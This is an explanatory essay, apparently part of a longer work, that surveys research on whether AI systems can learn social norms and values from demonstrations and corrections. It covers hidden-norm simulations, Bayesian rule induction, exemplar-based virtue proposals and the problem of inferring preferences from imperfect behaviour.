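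Human apprentices also learn from seeing other people's work corrected. An apprentice who sees the master take back someone else's sleeve may learn from the mistake without spoiling one. Written corrections often include the reason and sometimes the learner's objection, both of which were missing when an operator took over from the box-folding robot. Because language models learn from such corrections, the claim that they learn only from flawless performances is false.

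Pretraining on records of people being corrected does not correct the model's own mistakes, which may be different from those in the records. Pretraining also teaches the model to predict every line of an exchange in the same way, so the bad advice, the correction and the angry response all become more probable. A model could learn very well what a correction looks like and remain just as likely to make the mistake.

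Ouyang and colleagues chose an example to illustrate a weakness of InstructGPT, in which it was asked why it is important to eat socks after meditating. The model offered several theories but did not point out that the question rests on a false assumption, although people on the internet constantly point out such assumptions. The researchers suspect that too few requests in its later training contained false assumptions.

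Correcting a learner's own work identifies the mistake they made, and they can then try again. For a person, the correction may also affect their standing in the trade. The available experiments test only whether feedback on a learner's own work improves that work.

InstructGPT offers mixed evidence on whether a model can learn enough from text alone. GPT-3 was trained on text that included other people's corrections, but it was not fine-tuned. The contractors preferred the largest InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's 85 per cent of the time, so the text was evidently not enough. They also preferred models trained on rankings of model answers to models that had only copied demonstrations. But the extra training took less than 2 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3, and it improved answers in languages and on programming tasks that the contractors had barely covered. This suggests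 that GPT-3 had already learned much of what it needed from text, and that a little direct training helped it use what it had learned.

Wiliński and colleagues' two versions of PARED allow a closer comparison, because both started from the same cloned model and used the same demonstrations and features. The win rate was 85.8 per cent when the classifier kept adjusting to the model's current answers and 58.1 per cent when it stayed fixed. When the researchers removed length from the features, the rates were 84.6 and 83.7 per cent. Updating the classifier on current answers therefore made a large difference only when the learner had developed a new fault.

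Wulfmeier and colleagues similarly found that including the model's own answers in training barely improved its performance, though it made the inferred reward more reliable. They suggest that a model gains little from its own mistakes when it cannot take back a word it has written.

Cai and colleagues' model could correct itself because it reasoned at length before answering. On the number puzzles, it began proposing a combination, noticing that the total was too high and trying another. The cloned model did not do this, even though it had been pretrained on the same examples of people correcting themselves. The comparison is imperfect, however, because the cloned model had learned to answer without reasoning first.

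In the PARED and puzzle experiments, a formula or another program rather than a person responded to the learner, and no experiment varied how much correction the model had read about. A better test would give two copies of a model the same amount of criticism, with one receiving comments on its own answers and the other reading comments on someone else's. It would also need standards that were not in the pretraining text, because a model that has read thousands of reviews may already know most of what a critic will say about a poem.

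## AI newcomers learning a community's norms

A language model that behaves well in a familiar setting may only be repeating its training text. If it joins the back of a queue, it could be drawing on descriptions of queues instead of responding to what the people in front are doing. Testing whether a model can learn a group's norms from the group requires norms that were not in its training text. In 2026, two research teams tried this by placing a model among simulated agents that enforce a rule the model has not been told.

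Both teams test what they call normative competence. *NormGym* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) takes its definition from recent work by Gillian Hadfield, a co-author of both studies, and others. A normatively competent agent can detect sanctions, work out which behaviour caused them, and adjust its own conduct and its sanctioning of others. The paper gives the example of a new care home worker, who has to learn where to walk without disturbing residents, when it is all right to change the television channel and how people line up for snacks. Nobody has written these rules down, and a colleague's frown may be the only sign that the newcomer has broken one.

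Both teams chose arbitrary norms, which researchers call "silly rules". Real groups have many of them, such as rules about which words are rude or how far to stand from a stranger, and people enforce them as seriously as rules that prevent harm. A model can't work out such a norm from general knowledge. It could guess that people in a café disapprove of pushing, but not that everyone has to leave by the left-hand door. But because these norms have no purpose, the experiments cannot show whether a model would understand what a norm is for.

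### A café with an unstated rule

NormGym is a set of ten simulated places, including a café, a bank and a library. Each place is a grid with six to ten agents. The model being tested controls one agent, the newcomer, and ordinary planning programs control the rest. Each agent wears orange, green or blue to show its social group, and on each turn it moves one cell or waits. The newcomer has a two-part errand, such as ordering at the counter and then leaving.

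One of 50 hidden norms applies to everybody. An agent can always break it, but a red cross then appears beside the agent for one turn, visible to all the others. A violation loses the agent 20 points, and each part of the errand earns 10, so one violation cancels the reward for the whole errand.

The newcomer has 200 turns in the café to learn the norm. At least one of the planning programs ignores the norm, so the newcomer can see another agent being sanctioned. On each turn, the model writes down its best guess at the norm and how confident it is. Li and colleagues then keep the final guess unchanged and run three new episodes in the café and three in an unfamiliar setting, all designed so that the shortest route breaks the norm. The newcomer succeeds only if it completes the errand without breaking the norm.

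The table shows success rates in the café for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the two best models in the study.

| Type of norm | Example | Opus 5 | Sol | Sol, told the norm | Best human runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Leave only by the left door | 69.4% | 69.4% | 100% | 100% |
| Procedure | Never move on two turns in a row | 48.5% | 45.5% | 84.8% | 100% |
| Coordination | Queue in a zigzag | 66.7% | 20.8% | 91.7% | 88% |
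| Allocation | Each colour sits in its own area | 30.3% | 48.5% | 84.8% | 67% |
| All 50 norms (25 for people) | | 55.3% | 44.0% | 90.7% | 88% |

Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded in 24.0 per cent of episodes, and none of the four smaller models succeeded in more than 3.3 per cent. The errands themselves were easy, since Opus 5 completed 95.7 per cent of their parts. Most of what it learned carried over to unfamiliar places, where it succeeded 51.3 per cent of the time.

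Sol failed in 56 per cent of episodes when it had to discover the norm, but in only about 9 per cent when Li and colleagues told it the norm. Sol could usually follow the norm once it was told, so most of its failures came from not working out what the norm was.

The human figures are the best result for each norm, because Li and colleagues wanted to check that the tasks were solvable. They recruited 50 people to try two norms each from a random half of the 50 norms, so about four people tried each one. A typical person may do much worse than 88 per cent, and the results don't show whether the models are better or worse than that person.

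Li and colleagues also trained reinforcement learning programs from scratch, with a million turns of practice on each norm. Without penalties for violations and collisions, one of these programs completed every errand in the café but avoided violations in only 6.7 per cent of episodes. With the penalties, it avoided violations in 8.0 per cent of episodes but completed only 10.7 per cent of errands. It waited on more than half of its turns, and in about a fifth of episodes it waited the whole time. A program can avoid penalties by standing still, without learning which door to use.

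### Learning from one's own violations

Li and colleagues also had Sol judge how close each written guess was to the true norm. The stronger models' guesses improved quickly over the first 50 turns and then mostly leveled off, although the violations continued. Guesses improved most after the newcomer received a sanction, less after another agent did, and hardly at all after other agents complied.

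In one episode, Sol guessed that agents must not move within six cells of anyone from another group. Other agents made 173 such moves between turns 40 and 96 without a sanction, but Sol kept its guess until turn 96, when one of its own moves received a red cross.

A newcomer has good reason to pay attention to the sanctions it receives itself. When it acts on its guess, it expects no red cross, so getting one shows that the guess is wrong or incomplete. Another agent's red cross, however, may be what the guess predicted. This difference does not explain why Sol disregarded the 173 moves, since each contradicted its guess.

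The design of the test may have contributed. On every turn, the model receives a written record of recent turns, which includes sanctions against the newcomer but not those against other agents. Sanctions against other agents appear only as red crosses in the current picture and disappear on the next turn, so the model has no lasting record of them unless it mentioned them in its own reasoning. Human participants could remember the crosses, and most said they had relied on watching others, or equally on that and their own violations.

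With this reservation, the results suggest that models learn less from seeing others corrected than from being corrected themselves. The results apply only to learning within a single session, because the 200 turns do not change the model's weights. They do not show how much a model learns from corrections in its pretraining text.

Training did not fix the problem. Li and colleagues fine-tuned a small model, Qwen3-VL-4B, on 33 of the norms and tested it on the other 17. They compared several exercises:

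| Exercise | Success on new norms |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.0% |
| Pick the norm from a list after reading what happened | 3.9% |
| Choose a permitted move | 2.0% |
| Judge whether another agent's move breaks the norm | 0.0% |
| Both choose moves and judge them | 13.7% |

The best result is probably 7 successes in 51 episodes, assuming the usual three episodes per norm. The model learned the exercises. Its accuracy at judging other agents' moves rose from 53.4 to 79.9 per cent, where guessing would give 50. Yet when trained on this exercise alone, it still never completed an errand without a violation. The trained models also still learned almost nothing from watching others. A larger model might benefit more.

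### Silence as a sanction

In the second study, a newcomer that breaks the norm loses other agents' help. Wynn, Satija and colleagues (2026), in *Reading the Room*, had three language models discuss difficult multiple-choice questions. Each model wrote an answer with its reasoning, read what the others wrote, and revised its own over three rounds.

Two of the models are established members who know the norm, which is one of 48. It may require every message to contain a smiley, for example, or to use the invented word "velmish" in place of "a". The members share their reasoning with the newcomer if its message follows the norm, and otherwise reply only "No response." The newcomer is a small model that answers more questions correctly with the members' help, so breaking the norm tends to lower its accuracy.

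This silence is harder to learn from than a red cross, which follows a single move. The silence follows a whole message, and any feature of the message might have caused it.

The newcomer at first only watches the members, then takes part more often as it works through 50 questions. Wynn and colleagues set this schedule beforehand.

Wynn and colleagues first gave the newcomer only a record of its last ten discussions. The newcomer answered fewer than 30 per cent of the questions correctly and seldom followed the norm. Using a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet, did not solve the problem.

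But the newcomer's instructions never mentioned a norm. They only told it to find constructive ways to restart the discussion if the others would not engage. The models in NormGym knew to look for a norm, whereas this newcomer first had to suspect that one existed. That is realistic, because people who ignore someone rarely explain why. However, the newcomer's failure therefore does not show whether it could have found the norm if it had known to look.

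Wynn and colleagues then added a "normative module", a separate program that rewrites the newcomer's messages before it sends them. They tried four versions:

- **Direct Edit** reads transcripts of the members' discussions and changes the newcomer's message to match their patterns.
- **Infer + Edit** writes a short description of the norm from such transcripts, then changes the message to fit the description.
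- **Contrastive** compares the members' messages with those of the newcomer's that got no help, and looks for the difference.
- **Theory of Mind** estimates what each member believes the norm to be and what the newcomer is still unsure about.

The modules generally helped, but unevenly. Direct Edit did best, following the norm about 61 per cent of the time on average without producing a description of it. Infer + Edit reached 63 per cent on Gemma 4 31B, the strongest of three models, but only 12 and 6 per cent on the other two. If the description it infers is wrong, every message based on that description will be wrong too. Copying what the members did was more reliable here than inferring the rule behind it, at least with weaker models.

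Some failures had little to do with understanding the norm. The modules followed norms that required a small insertion, such as a symbol, 61 per cent of the time, but norms that required a word an exact number of times only 17 per cent of the time. A program may have learned that "true" has to appear exactly twice and still miscount. Other differences are harder to explain. Direct Edit, running on the model Qwen3 8B, began its messages with the invented word "gramblix" 62 per cent of the time when that was the norm, but with "zorbax" less than 2 per cent of the time when that was the norm.

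### Copying habits that nobody enforces

A newcomer also has to tell a group's norms from its members' habits. An apprentice whose master hums while sewing needs to learn the sewing but not the humming. Wynn and colleagues tested this by giving individual members habits that had no effect on whether anyone got a reply.

In one run, the norm was to include a lightning-bolt symbol. Members also habitually used a star and the words "side" and "velmish". The Theory of Mind description correctly included the lightning bolt as a norm, but it also presented the three habits as compulsory and gave the star a made-up purpose, marking secondary points in lists.

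The modules that followed the norm best tended to copy the most habits, and many copied habits more often than they followed the norm. The Contrastive and Theory of Mind modules, which take sanctions into account, copied somewhat fewer habits.

Copying everything can be a sensible strategy for an unsure newcomer, because an extra star does no harm but leaving out the wrong feature leads to silence. To give copying a downside, Wynn and colleagues limited messages to 200 words, told the newcomer and the module about the limit, and gave members habits such as opening with a 14-line sonnet. A newcomer that copied these habits would have little room left for its answer.

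Accuracy and norm-following both fell steeply, by more than half with Gemma 4 31B, the strongest model. Wynn and colleagues conclude that the modules kept copying despite the disadvantage. They reasonably infer this from the lower scores, but the long habits may also have made the norm harder to spot in the members' messages.

Wynn and colleagues contrast this with young children, who also copy pointless actions, often because they think the actions are norms. They cite research by Stefanie Keupp and others in which preschool children copied fewer of these actions when copying had a downside.

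NormGym produced a more favourable result. Li and colleagues retested Sol on eight norms it had followed perfectly, this time giving all the other agents an extra habit that nobody enforced. In some episodes the other agents all left by the same door, and in others they paused after every move. Sol still succeeded every time on six of the norms but did worse on the other two, both of which banned a particular door. In one of these cases, it took the pauses as a sign of a rule about queueing and giving way, and missed the rule about the door.

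The two studies differ in several ways that could explain this:

- **The models.** Li and colleagues tested only Sol, and only on norms it had already mastered. The modules in the debate study ran on small and mid-sized models.
- **The instructions.** Direct Edit is told to make messages consistent with the patterns in the transcripts. When it copies a star, it is doing what it was asked to do.
- **The evidence.** In the café, a newcomer who walks without pausing and gets no red cross has learned that pausing is optional. In the debate, a message that lacks both the lightning bolt and the star meets with silence, which could be because of either. The newcomer can separate them only by sending one without the other.
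- **Who has the habit.** Individual members had their own habits in the debate, so a newcomer could in principle notice that only one of them used stars. But Theory of Mind receives the members' messages without labels showing who wrote which.
- **The measure.** Wynn and colleagues counted how often the newcomer copied a habit. Li and colleagues measured success and examined the written guesses. A newcomer in the café could copy a harmless habit and still succeed.

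The last difference matters because the strongest models in NormGym also inferred rules that did not exist. Li and colleagues split each model's final guesses into individual rules, again with Sol as the judge. Of Opus 5's rules, 43 per cent were not in the norm. In one case, it correctly described a queue that bent to the left, but added a required exit route and areas to keep out of. Opus 5 still had the highest success rate. Staying out of a permitted area rarely breaks a norm, so the test does little to discourage extra rules.

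The distractor test therefore shows that an unenforced habit usually did not stop Sol from following norms it could already learn. Researchers would have to test the same model in both settings to find out whether Sol would leave out the stars in a debate.

### Inferring a norm from what people forgo

Seeing others comply with a norm can be good evidence that it exists, though language models in NormGym learned almost nothing this way. If several hungry people walk past an unguarded apple tree, there may be a rule against picking the apples. *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games* (Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan, 2024) describes simulated agents that make this kind of inference. A newcomer among them assumes from the start that everyone follows some shared set of norms while pursuing their own interests, but does not know what those norms are.

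The agents collect apples, which grow back more slowly when few are left or when the nearby river is dirty. Each agent has a marked territory, and some are cleaners. Possible norms include not taking apples from another agent's territory, cleaning the river within 20 turns once it is more than 30 per cent polluted, and paying the cleaners.

The newcomer updates its beliefs by Bayes' rule. The probability of a norm after an observation is proportional to its earlier probability multiplied by how likely the observed action would be if the norm existed. Suppose the newcomer gives a 10 per cent probability to a norm against taking apples from another agent's territory. It then sees an agent walk past a ripe apple there. If this happens 95 per cent of the time when the norm exists and 20 per cent of the time when it doesn't, the new probability is

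(0.1 × 0.95) / (0.1 × 0.95 + 0.9 × 0.2) = 0.35.

If a second agent also passes the apple, the probability rises to 71 per cent, and a third raises it to 92 per cent. If a fourth agent takes the apple, the probability falls to 43 per cent. The newcomer can combine evidence from four agents because it assumes that they all follow the same norms. Without this assumption, it would have to learn about each agent separately.

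An agent then either follows every norm whose probability is above a threshold, or follows a random sample of norms for a while, with more probable norms more likely to be included. Its reward function adds points for apples and subtracts a penalty for breaking a norm, in proportion to the probability the agent assigns to that norm. The agent's goals are therefore separate from its beliefs about what the group permits. In the two-player assistance games, a tailor's assistant could learn the street's rule only as one of the tailor's own preferences.

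Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan report that programs that learn habits from sanctions by trial and error needed at least a hundred times as much experience as their newcomers. Norms also survived as new agents replaced experienced ones, and groups whose members began with different beliefs about the norms came to agree.

These newcomers had a lot of help. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan wrote the language in which agents express possible norms, much as Abbeel and Ng chose the features for their driving program. The newcomer can also see everything the others do. It needs a fairly accurate idea of what they want, because otherwise it could not tell that they were giving up something they wanted.

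Another weakness of the method is that its updates ignore sanctions. If every agent paused after each move for no reason, as in Li and colleagues' distractor test, a newcomer that could express this as a rule would probably conclude that pausing was a norm. It would then pause too, giving the next newcomer even more evidence. Some real customs may have begun this way, but the method cannot distinguish them from rules that the group enforces. The language models had the opposite weakness because they learned mainly from sanctions against themselves.

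### Scripted members and temporary newcomers

The operator who took over from a box-folding robot was correcting one machine's work, while the agents in both 2026 studies uphold a standard that applies to everyone, though they do so mechanically. NormGym's planning programs either always follow the norm or always ignore it. Fixed instructions determine when the debate members, which are language models, refuse to help. None of these agents can overlook a first offence, give a hint or admit that a rule is pointless.

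The norm is fixed within each NormGym episode, and also in the debates. Li and colleagues acknowledge that NormGym's sanctions are public, immediate and always correct. In a workshop, people disagree about what the rules are, enforce them against some people more than others, and may not show their disapproval until weeks later. A newcomer there sometimes receives a sanction it does not deserve and has to decide whether to change its behaviour or object, a choice that cannot arise in NormGym.

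The newcomers do not become lasting members either. In NormGym's final tests, a newcomer starts each episode with its written guess but no reputation, however many norms it broke in earlier ones. In the debate, each message counts on its own, so a newcomer that has broken the norm forty times gets a full reply as soon as it includes a smiley.

The definition of normative competence also includes sanctioning others, but neither study gives the newcomer a way to do this. The closest is the exercise in which a model judges whether another agent's move breaks the norm, and its judgements don't affect that agent. Oldenburg and Zhi-Xuan's newcomers eventually become the experienced agents others learn from, but they pass the norms on only by following them.

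## Arguments that machines can learn values as apprentices do

The newcomers in NormGym and the debates had to learn rules about doors and smileys. The researchers picked these rules because they serve no purpose. Other researchers hope that machines can learn virtues such as honesty from the conduct of admirable people. Anyone who argued that machines can do this because apprentices do would be using "apprenticeship" in two senses. Few researchers argue that way, though, and the most serious objections to learning values from behaviour would still apply if the technique had another name.

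### Learning from exemplars

In *The Virtuous Machine*, Berberich and Diepold (2018) propose that engineers base moral machines on Aristotle's ethics, which treats virtues as dispositions that people acquire through practice and experience. Part of their proposal is apprenticeship learning in the strict sense, with moral exemplars (people of outstanding character) as the experts.

Berberich and Diepold consider taking demonstrations from texts that describe exemplary conduct, such as Plutarch's biographies, the Bible and reports about Muhammad. Each culture could vote on whose example its machines should follow. But they think these texts contain too few examples, from situations too unlike modern ones. They suggest collecting new demonstrations from many people in standard test situations, and expect these people to behave better than usual because they know someone is recording them.

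That might improve the recordings while making them harder to interpret. Someone who gives up a bus seat because a camera is running may mainly want to look kind. A program that infers people's aims from their actions could then learn the wrong aim, even though the action was right.

Berberich and Diepold write that learning from virtuous exemplars "has been a process of aligning values for centuries", so it seems reasonable to build machines that can imitate in the same way. But they also write that people learn morals from how others react to immoral conduct, and from thinking over what they have done and scolding or praising themselves. The centuries of success came from all three influences together, and a machine trained on a set of recordings gets only the exemplars.

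Govindarajulu, Bringsjord and Ghosh (2018), in *Toward the Engineering of Virtuous Machines*, also start from exemplars but do not infer a reward function. They translate into formal logic a theory by the philosopher Linda Zagzebski, in which people recognise exemplars by admiring them. Their learner works as follows:

1. It admires another agent's action if it is pleased and believes that the action was good, meaning that the action's total utility is above zero.
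2. It treats an agent as an exemplar after admiring that agent a set number of times.
3. It looks for the exemplar's traits by generalising from several observed actions. If the exemplar told the truth to Alice, Bob and Charlie, the trait is telling the truth to anyone.
4. It adopts the trait.

In a small simulation by Govindarajulu and colleagues, a seller truthfully described one new item and one old one. An observer that already regarded the seller as an exemplar learned to describe items truthfully too. The researchers mention the philosopher Julia Annas's comparison of becoming virtuous to becoming a good pianist, but their logic does not depend on it, and they do not call their method apprenticeship learning.

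The weak point is the first step, because the learner needs a utility function that identifies good actions before it can admire anyone. The observer learns honesty from the seller, but the programmer supplies the standard that makes honesty admirable. Govindarajulu and colleagues list the source of these utility functions as one of their open questions. A tailor's apprentice also needs some idea of whom to admire, but can get it partly by noticing whom the other tailors consult.

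*Artificial virtuous agents in a multiagent tragedy of the commons* (2022) objects that Berberich and Diepold leave out the technical detail needed to build their machine, and that relying on exemplars alone has problems. It also raises the question of what a virtuous engineer would be like, since engineers would build the machines.

Stuart Russell, who helped to develop inverse reinforcement learning, has made a different kind of case for learning values from behaviour. *Value Alignment or Misalignment* (Arnold, Kasenberg and Scheutz, 2017) quotes a passage in which Russell, Dewey and Tegmark write that a program could work out what a "rational or nearly rational actor" prefers by watching it act. This claim is about what an observer can infer, and its strength does not depend on human apprenticeship. A method by Peschl, Zgonnikov and colleagues (2022) does not depend on it either. The method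 combines demonstrations of different social norms into one policy and lets people adjust the balance between them.

Of these researchers, only Berberich and Diepold use the technical term and also appeal to human learning, and even they appeal to exemplars and habit rather than to life in a trade. The argument from the word "apprenticeship" is therefore rare in this literature, though a reader new to the term could easily come up with it.

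### Where the word changes meaning

Written out in full, the argument would be:

1. People acquire a trade's values through apprenticeship.
2. Machines undergo apprenticeship learning.
3. Therefore, machines can acquire values in the same way.

The first line is about human apprenticeship and the second is about a technique. When definitions replace the terms, the first becomes the claim that people acquire a trade's values by working in it among people who already practise it. The second becomes the claim that programs compute how to do a task from recordings of an expert. Both can be true, but they no longer share anything that would lead to the third.

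The word "values" also changes meaning between people and machines. A tailor who has acquired the values of the trade is ashamed of a crooked seam and may refuse to sew one. The nearest equivalent in the 2004 driving program is a set of weights, and Abbeel and Ng did not claim that these were the driver's own.

One could repair the argument by adding the premise that the technique includes whatever passes on values in human apprenticeship, but nobody has yet identified what that is. Apprentices in Monrovia became respectable tailors with little praise or blame, while mothers in Nabenchauk guided their daughters' hands. The experiment with stone tools compared several ways of learning a skill, not values. The added premise might be true of some machine, such as a robot that worked among tailors for years and had to answer to them. Showing this would require evidence about the robot itself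 rather than the name of its training method.

Berberich and Diepold's paper has a similar gap in its use of the word "experience". They point out that machines improve at tasks through experience and that, for Aristotle, people improve in virtue through experience. They conclude that a virtuous machine appears possible if one equates doing the task well with acting virtuously. But a program's experience may be a file of recordings, whereas Aristotle was explaining that the young lack practical wisdom because they have not lived long enough. Equating task performance with virtue also assumes that somebody can already score virtue, and Berberich and Diepold themselves call the exact specification of such a reward the major challenge.

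### The opposite mistake

The fact that people acquire values by working in a community also does not show that programs without a community cannot learn values from demonstrations. People learn French by growing up in Lyon, but someone who has never left Osaka can learn it too.

The critic needs the stronger premise that only a member of a community can learn what it values. That is doubtful, at least if learning a value means finding out what it is. A historian can work out from letters and court records what a medieval guild considered shameful, even though no guild member is alive to correct mistakes. The historian can do this without coming to share the guild's values. But the historian grew up in some other community, so the example does not show that a program could do the same.

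*Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance* (Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz, 2018) describes norm inference, in which a program looks for a rule that would explain a set of recordings. The program expresses the rule in temporal logic, a formal language with terms for "always", "next" and "until".

The program looks for a short rule that the recorded behaviour breaks much less than random behaviour would. Without the comparison to random behaviour, it could propose "never fly" as the rule behind anyone's walk to work. To measure how badly a run breaks a rule, the program counts the fewest moments it would have to delete for the rest to comply, giving later moments less weight.

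In a test on 50 grids of 16 cells each, the demonstrators followed no rules and only maximised randomly chosen rewards. Even so, policies based on the rules the program inferred often earned about as much reward as the demonstrators did. The program worked only from recordings, and no community responded to it.

The test shows that a program outside any community can extract a useful rule from demonstrations. These rules concerned cells on a grid, however, so the test does not show that a program can discover a moral norm. Several objections also suggest that recordings often contain too little evidence to identify a particular value.

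### A driver who goes too slowly

Even a perfect expert's behaviour fits many reward functions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show that the problem is worse when the expert may make mistakes, because an observer then has to infer the mistakes as well as the aims.

Suppose a driver always drives at 40 miles an hour on an empty road with a limit of 60. She may like driving slowly, or she may want to drive at 60 but misjudge her speed. The table adds two stranger explanations.

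| What the driver wants | How she chooses a speed | Her speed | What a helpful car would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| To do 40 | She judges her speed correctly | 40 | Stay at 40 |
| To do 60 | Every speed feels half as fast again as it is | 40 | Speed up to 60 |
| To be as far from 40 as possible | She always picks what she likes least | 40 | Avoid 40 |
| Nothing in particular | She drives at 40 whatever she wants | 40 | Anything |

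Armstrong and Mindermann use the term "planner" for whatever turns a person's aims into actions, including any biases. If R is the reward function and p is the planner, the person's policy is π = p(R). In the second row, the reward for a speed v could be −(v − 60)², which is highest at 60. The planner picks the speed that feels like 60, so 1.5v = 60 and v = 40.

An observer can see a person's policy (π) but wants to know their reward function (R). Armstrong and Mindermann prove that for any policy and any reward function, some planner maps the reward function to the policy. The proof needs only a planner that ignores the reward function and always produces that policy. Therefore, even an observer who knows exactly what the person would do in every situation cannot rule out any aim from behaviour alone.

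One reply is to choose the simplest explanation, which Armstrong and Mindermann define as the one that the shortest computer program can produce. Any explanation has to reproduce the driver's behaviour, so it cannot be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The explanation in the last row, that she does this and wants nothing, adds hardly anything to such a description, so it is very short. Another very short explanation is that at every moment she wants to do exactly what she is doing.

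The true explanation is probably longer, because it has to describe a person's biases in detail. Armstrong and Mindermann mention an experiment in which the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full account would have to give the size of this effect and explain why it seems larger for chocolate than for wine. Choosing the shortest explanation would therefore favour empty ones over the true one.

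We also cannot use simplicity to distinguish an explanation from its exact opposite. The third row reverses both the aim and the way of choosing in the first, but it is almost as simple because the reversal adds little more than two minus signs.

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true explanation is longer, and the lengths also depend on the computer language. The proof that each reward function fits some planner has neither limitation.

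Even a better test, such as giving the driver an accurate speedometer, would leave the observer relying on assumptions. If she then speeds up to 60, most people would conclude that she had misjudged her speed. But she might like 40 and be unable to resist pushing the needle up to the limit. If she says she had no idea she was going so slowly, the observer has to assume that she is sincere and knows her own mind.

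Choosing between these explanations requires an assumption, for example that people's choices reflect their aims better when they have accurate information. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative and argue that nobody can derive them from observation alone. They also point out that people often agree about who is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions.

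A tailor's apprentice therefore faces the same logical problem as a program. Working among tailors does not remove the problem, because the apprentice must also interpret the master's scolding. The master may care about the seam, or may be in a bad mood. The apprentice presumably copes because he starts with roughly the right assumptions about people. The proof therefore does not support the critic's claim that machines cannot learn values because they lack a community.

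Armstrong and Mindermann see "no reason for despair" and hope that a few assumptions and enough data will be sufficient. A few modest ones would rule out the last two rows of the table. The first two rows are harder to tell apart because both describe an ordinary driver.

### Wrong assumptions about the expert

Programs that infer rewards already make assumptions about people. Many assume "noisy rationality", in which people choose better options more often but sometimes slip. The probability that a person chooses an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. This model allows for random mistakes but not for a driver who makes the same mistake every day.

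Suppose the slow driver can choose only between 40 and 60, and does 40 on 95 of 100 trips. If she is noisily rational, the estimated difference in value between the two speeds is the logarithm of 95/5, or 2.94 in favour of 40, with the usual margin of error of about 0.9. If she makes 1,000 trips in the same proportions, the estimate is still 2.94, but the margin shrinks to about 0.3. If she really wants to do 60 and misjudges her speed, the estimate is wrong, and the extra 900 trips only make the program more certain of it.

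One remedy is to infer the mistake together with the preference. Armstrong and Mindermann cite programs by Evans and colleagues that do this for particular biases, such as planning only a short way ahead. But a program can find only the biases that its designers have allowed for. Skalse and Abate study the general problem of wrong assumptions about the expert in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), and how much these assumptions can change the inferred reward in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024).

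The problem is likely to be greater for values than for driving speeds, because people often fail to live up to their values in predictable ways. A master tailor may believe in being patient with customers but lose his temper and shout at them every Saturday afternoon. A program that assumes he is nearly rational will infer that he values shouting on Saturdays. An apprentice who hears him apologise on Monday has some evidence that the shouting was a mistake. A recording could include the apology too, but the program would need to treat it as a comment on his earlier behaviour rather than as another thing he likes doing.

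### Rules that depend on what happened before

Arnold and colleagues instead object that the usual kind of reward function cannot express some norms, because it scores the present situation, the action and what comes next, but not how the learner got there.

The proof uses three situations, which we can picture as a hospital kitchen, a corridor and a ward. A robot coming from the kitchen should go through the corridor to the ward, and one coming from the ward should go through it to the kitchen. If the robot's policy can depend only on its current location, every reward function has a best policy that makes the same turn in the corridor each time. A robot that always turns towards the ward never gets back to the kitchen. If it tosses a coin instead, it makes the wrong turn half the time.

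Kasenberg and colleagues then tested a simulated care robot. At each step the patient had a 10 per cent chance of consenting to care and a 10 per cent chance of withdrawing consent. The robot was supposed to give care after consent and stop after a withdrawal. The program had data on whether a signal had just arrived and whether the robot had given care on the previous step, but no record of the patient's last signal. It received 30 demonstrations in each of 500 trials, and in every trial inverse reinforcement learning chose the wrong action on 30 to 70 per cent of steps.

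They attribute the failure to missing memory, but their robot had a substitute for memory. It could follow the norm by repeating its previous action until the patient gave a new signal. A reward function that scored actions could express this rule, for example by giving a point for continuing when there was no signal and a point for obeying a signal. The program in the test instead scored only the six possible situations. The robot's choice had no effect on the patient's next signal, so these scores could only favour always giving care or never giving it. The experiment therefore shows the weakness of a very narrow kind of reward function. The corridor example is stronger, because nothing there indicates where the robot has been.

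Supporters of inverse reinforcement learning can reply that engineers should add the missing history to the description of the situation. Kasenberg and colleagues answer that engineers who know which part of the history matters practically know the norm already. Recording the entire history would not help, because the learner would never meet the same situation twice. Kasenberg and colleagues accept that a program could learn what to remember while it learns the reward, and say that norm inference does something similar.

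Their answer is weaker against language models, for which the situation is all the text so far. No two long conversations are the same, but a language model can often apply what it learned from one to another. The objection applies to programs with too little memory and does not rule out learning a norm from demonstrations.

Norm inference needs someone to supply the basic statements from which it builds rules, such as "the patient has consented", much as Abbeel and Ng supplied features. Kasenberg and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. They also say that their program could in principle find the consent norm but would take a long time, and they did not report a run in which it found the norm.

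### Fines and prohibitions

Norms differ from rewards in more than memory. Arnold and colleagues imagine a program in a shop, where a trinket costs $30 and is worth $60 to the program. The program can buy the trinket and gain 30 points, or steal it and lose 100 points if caught. If the chance of getting caught is 10 per cent, theft gains 60 − 0.1 × 100 = 50 points on average, so the program steals, and another program that learns by watching it will steal too.

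A penalty of 1,000 would make theft unprofitable at that risk, but theft would become profitable again if the risk fell below 3 per cent, because the program treats the penalty as one of the costs of a trinket. Most shoppers do not recalculate whether to steal whenever a guard leaves. However, a recording of an honest shopper does not show whether she has ruled out theft or refrains only because she expects to get caught.

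Arnold and colleagues therefore propose a hybrid in which explicit norms limit what the program may do and it maximises its reward within those limits. In their example, a small grid has two goals, and the program learns to go to the more distant one because a norm forbids the nearer one, however much reward it offers. They think a program could also learn norms from spoken instructions or from behaviour, so engineers wouldn't have to write every norm by hand. Varys, Cerutti and colleagues (2025) have since proposed another hybrid of norms and reinforcement learning in *HAVA*.

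Strict limits cause trouble when norms conflict. Arnold and colleagues give the example of opening a fire hydrant to cool children in a heatwave while emergency drought rules restrict water use. *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution* (2018) points out that inverse reinforcement learning handles such conflicts only implicitly, by learning a single reward function that may be a compromise between opposing principles. Peschl and colleagues' method makes the compromise adjustable, but someone still has to choose the balance.

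A more basic objection is that people expect reasons. In Arnold and colleagues' example, a robot in a queue might explain that it wants a ticket, or that this is how a queue works. The reward function behind its behaviour contains neither explanation. The reason matters when circumstances change, for example if the ticket office closes. Arnold and Scheutz later argued, in *Understanding the spirit of a norm*, that capturing this spirit takes common-sense reasoning as well as learning from data.

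### Borrowed words

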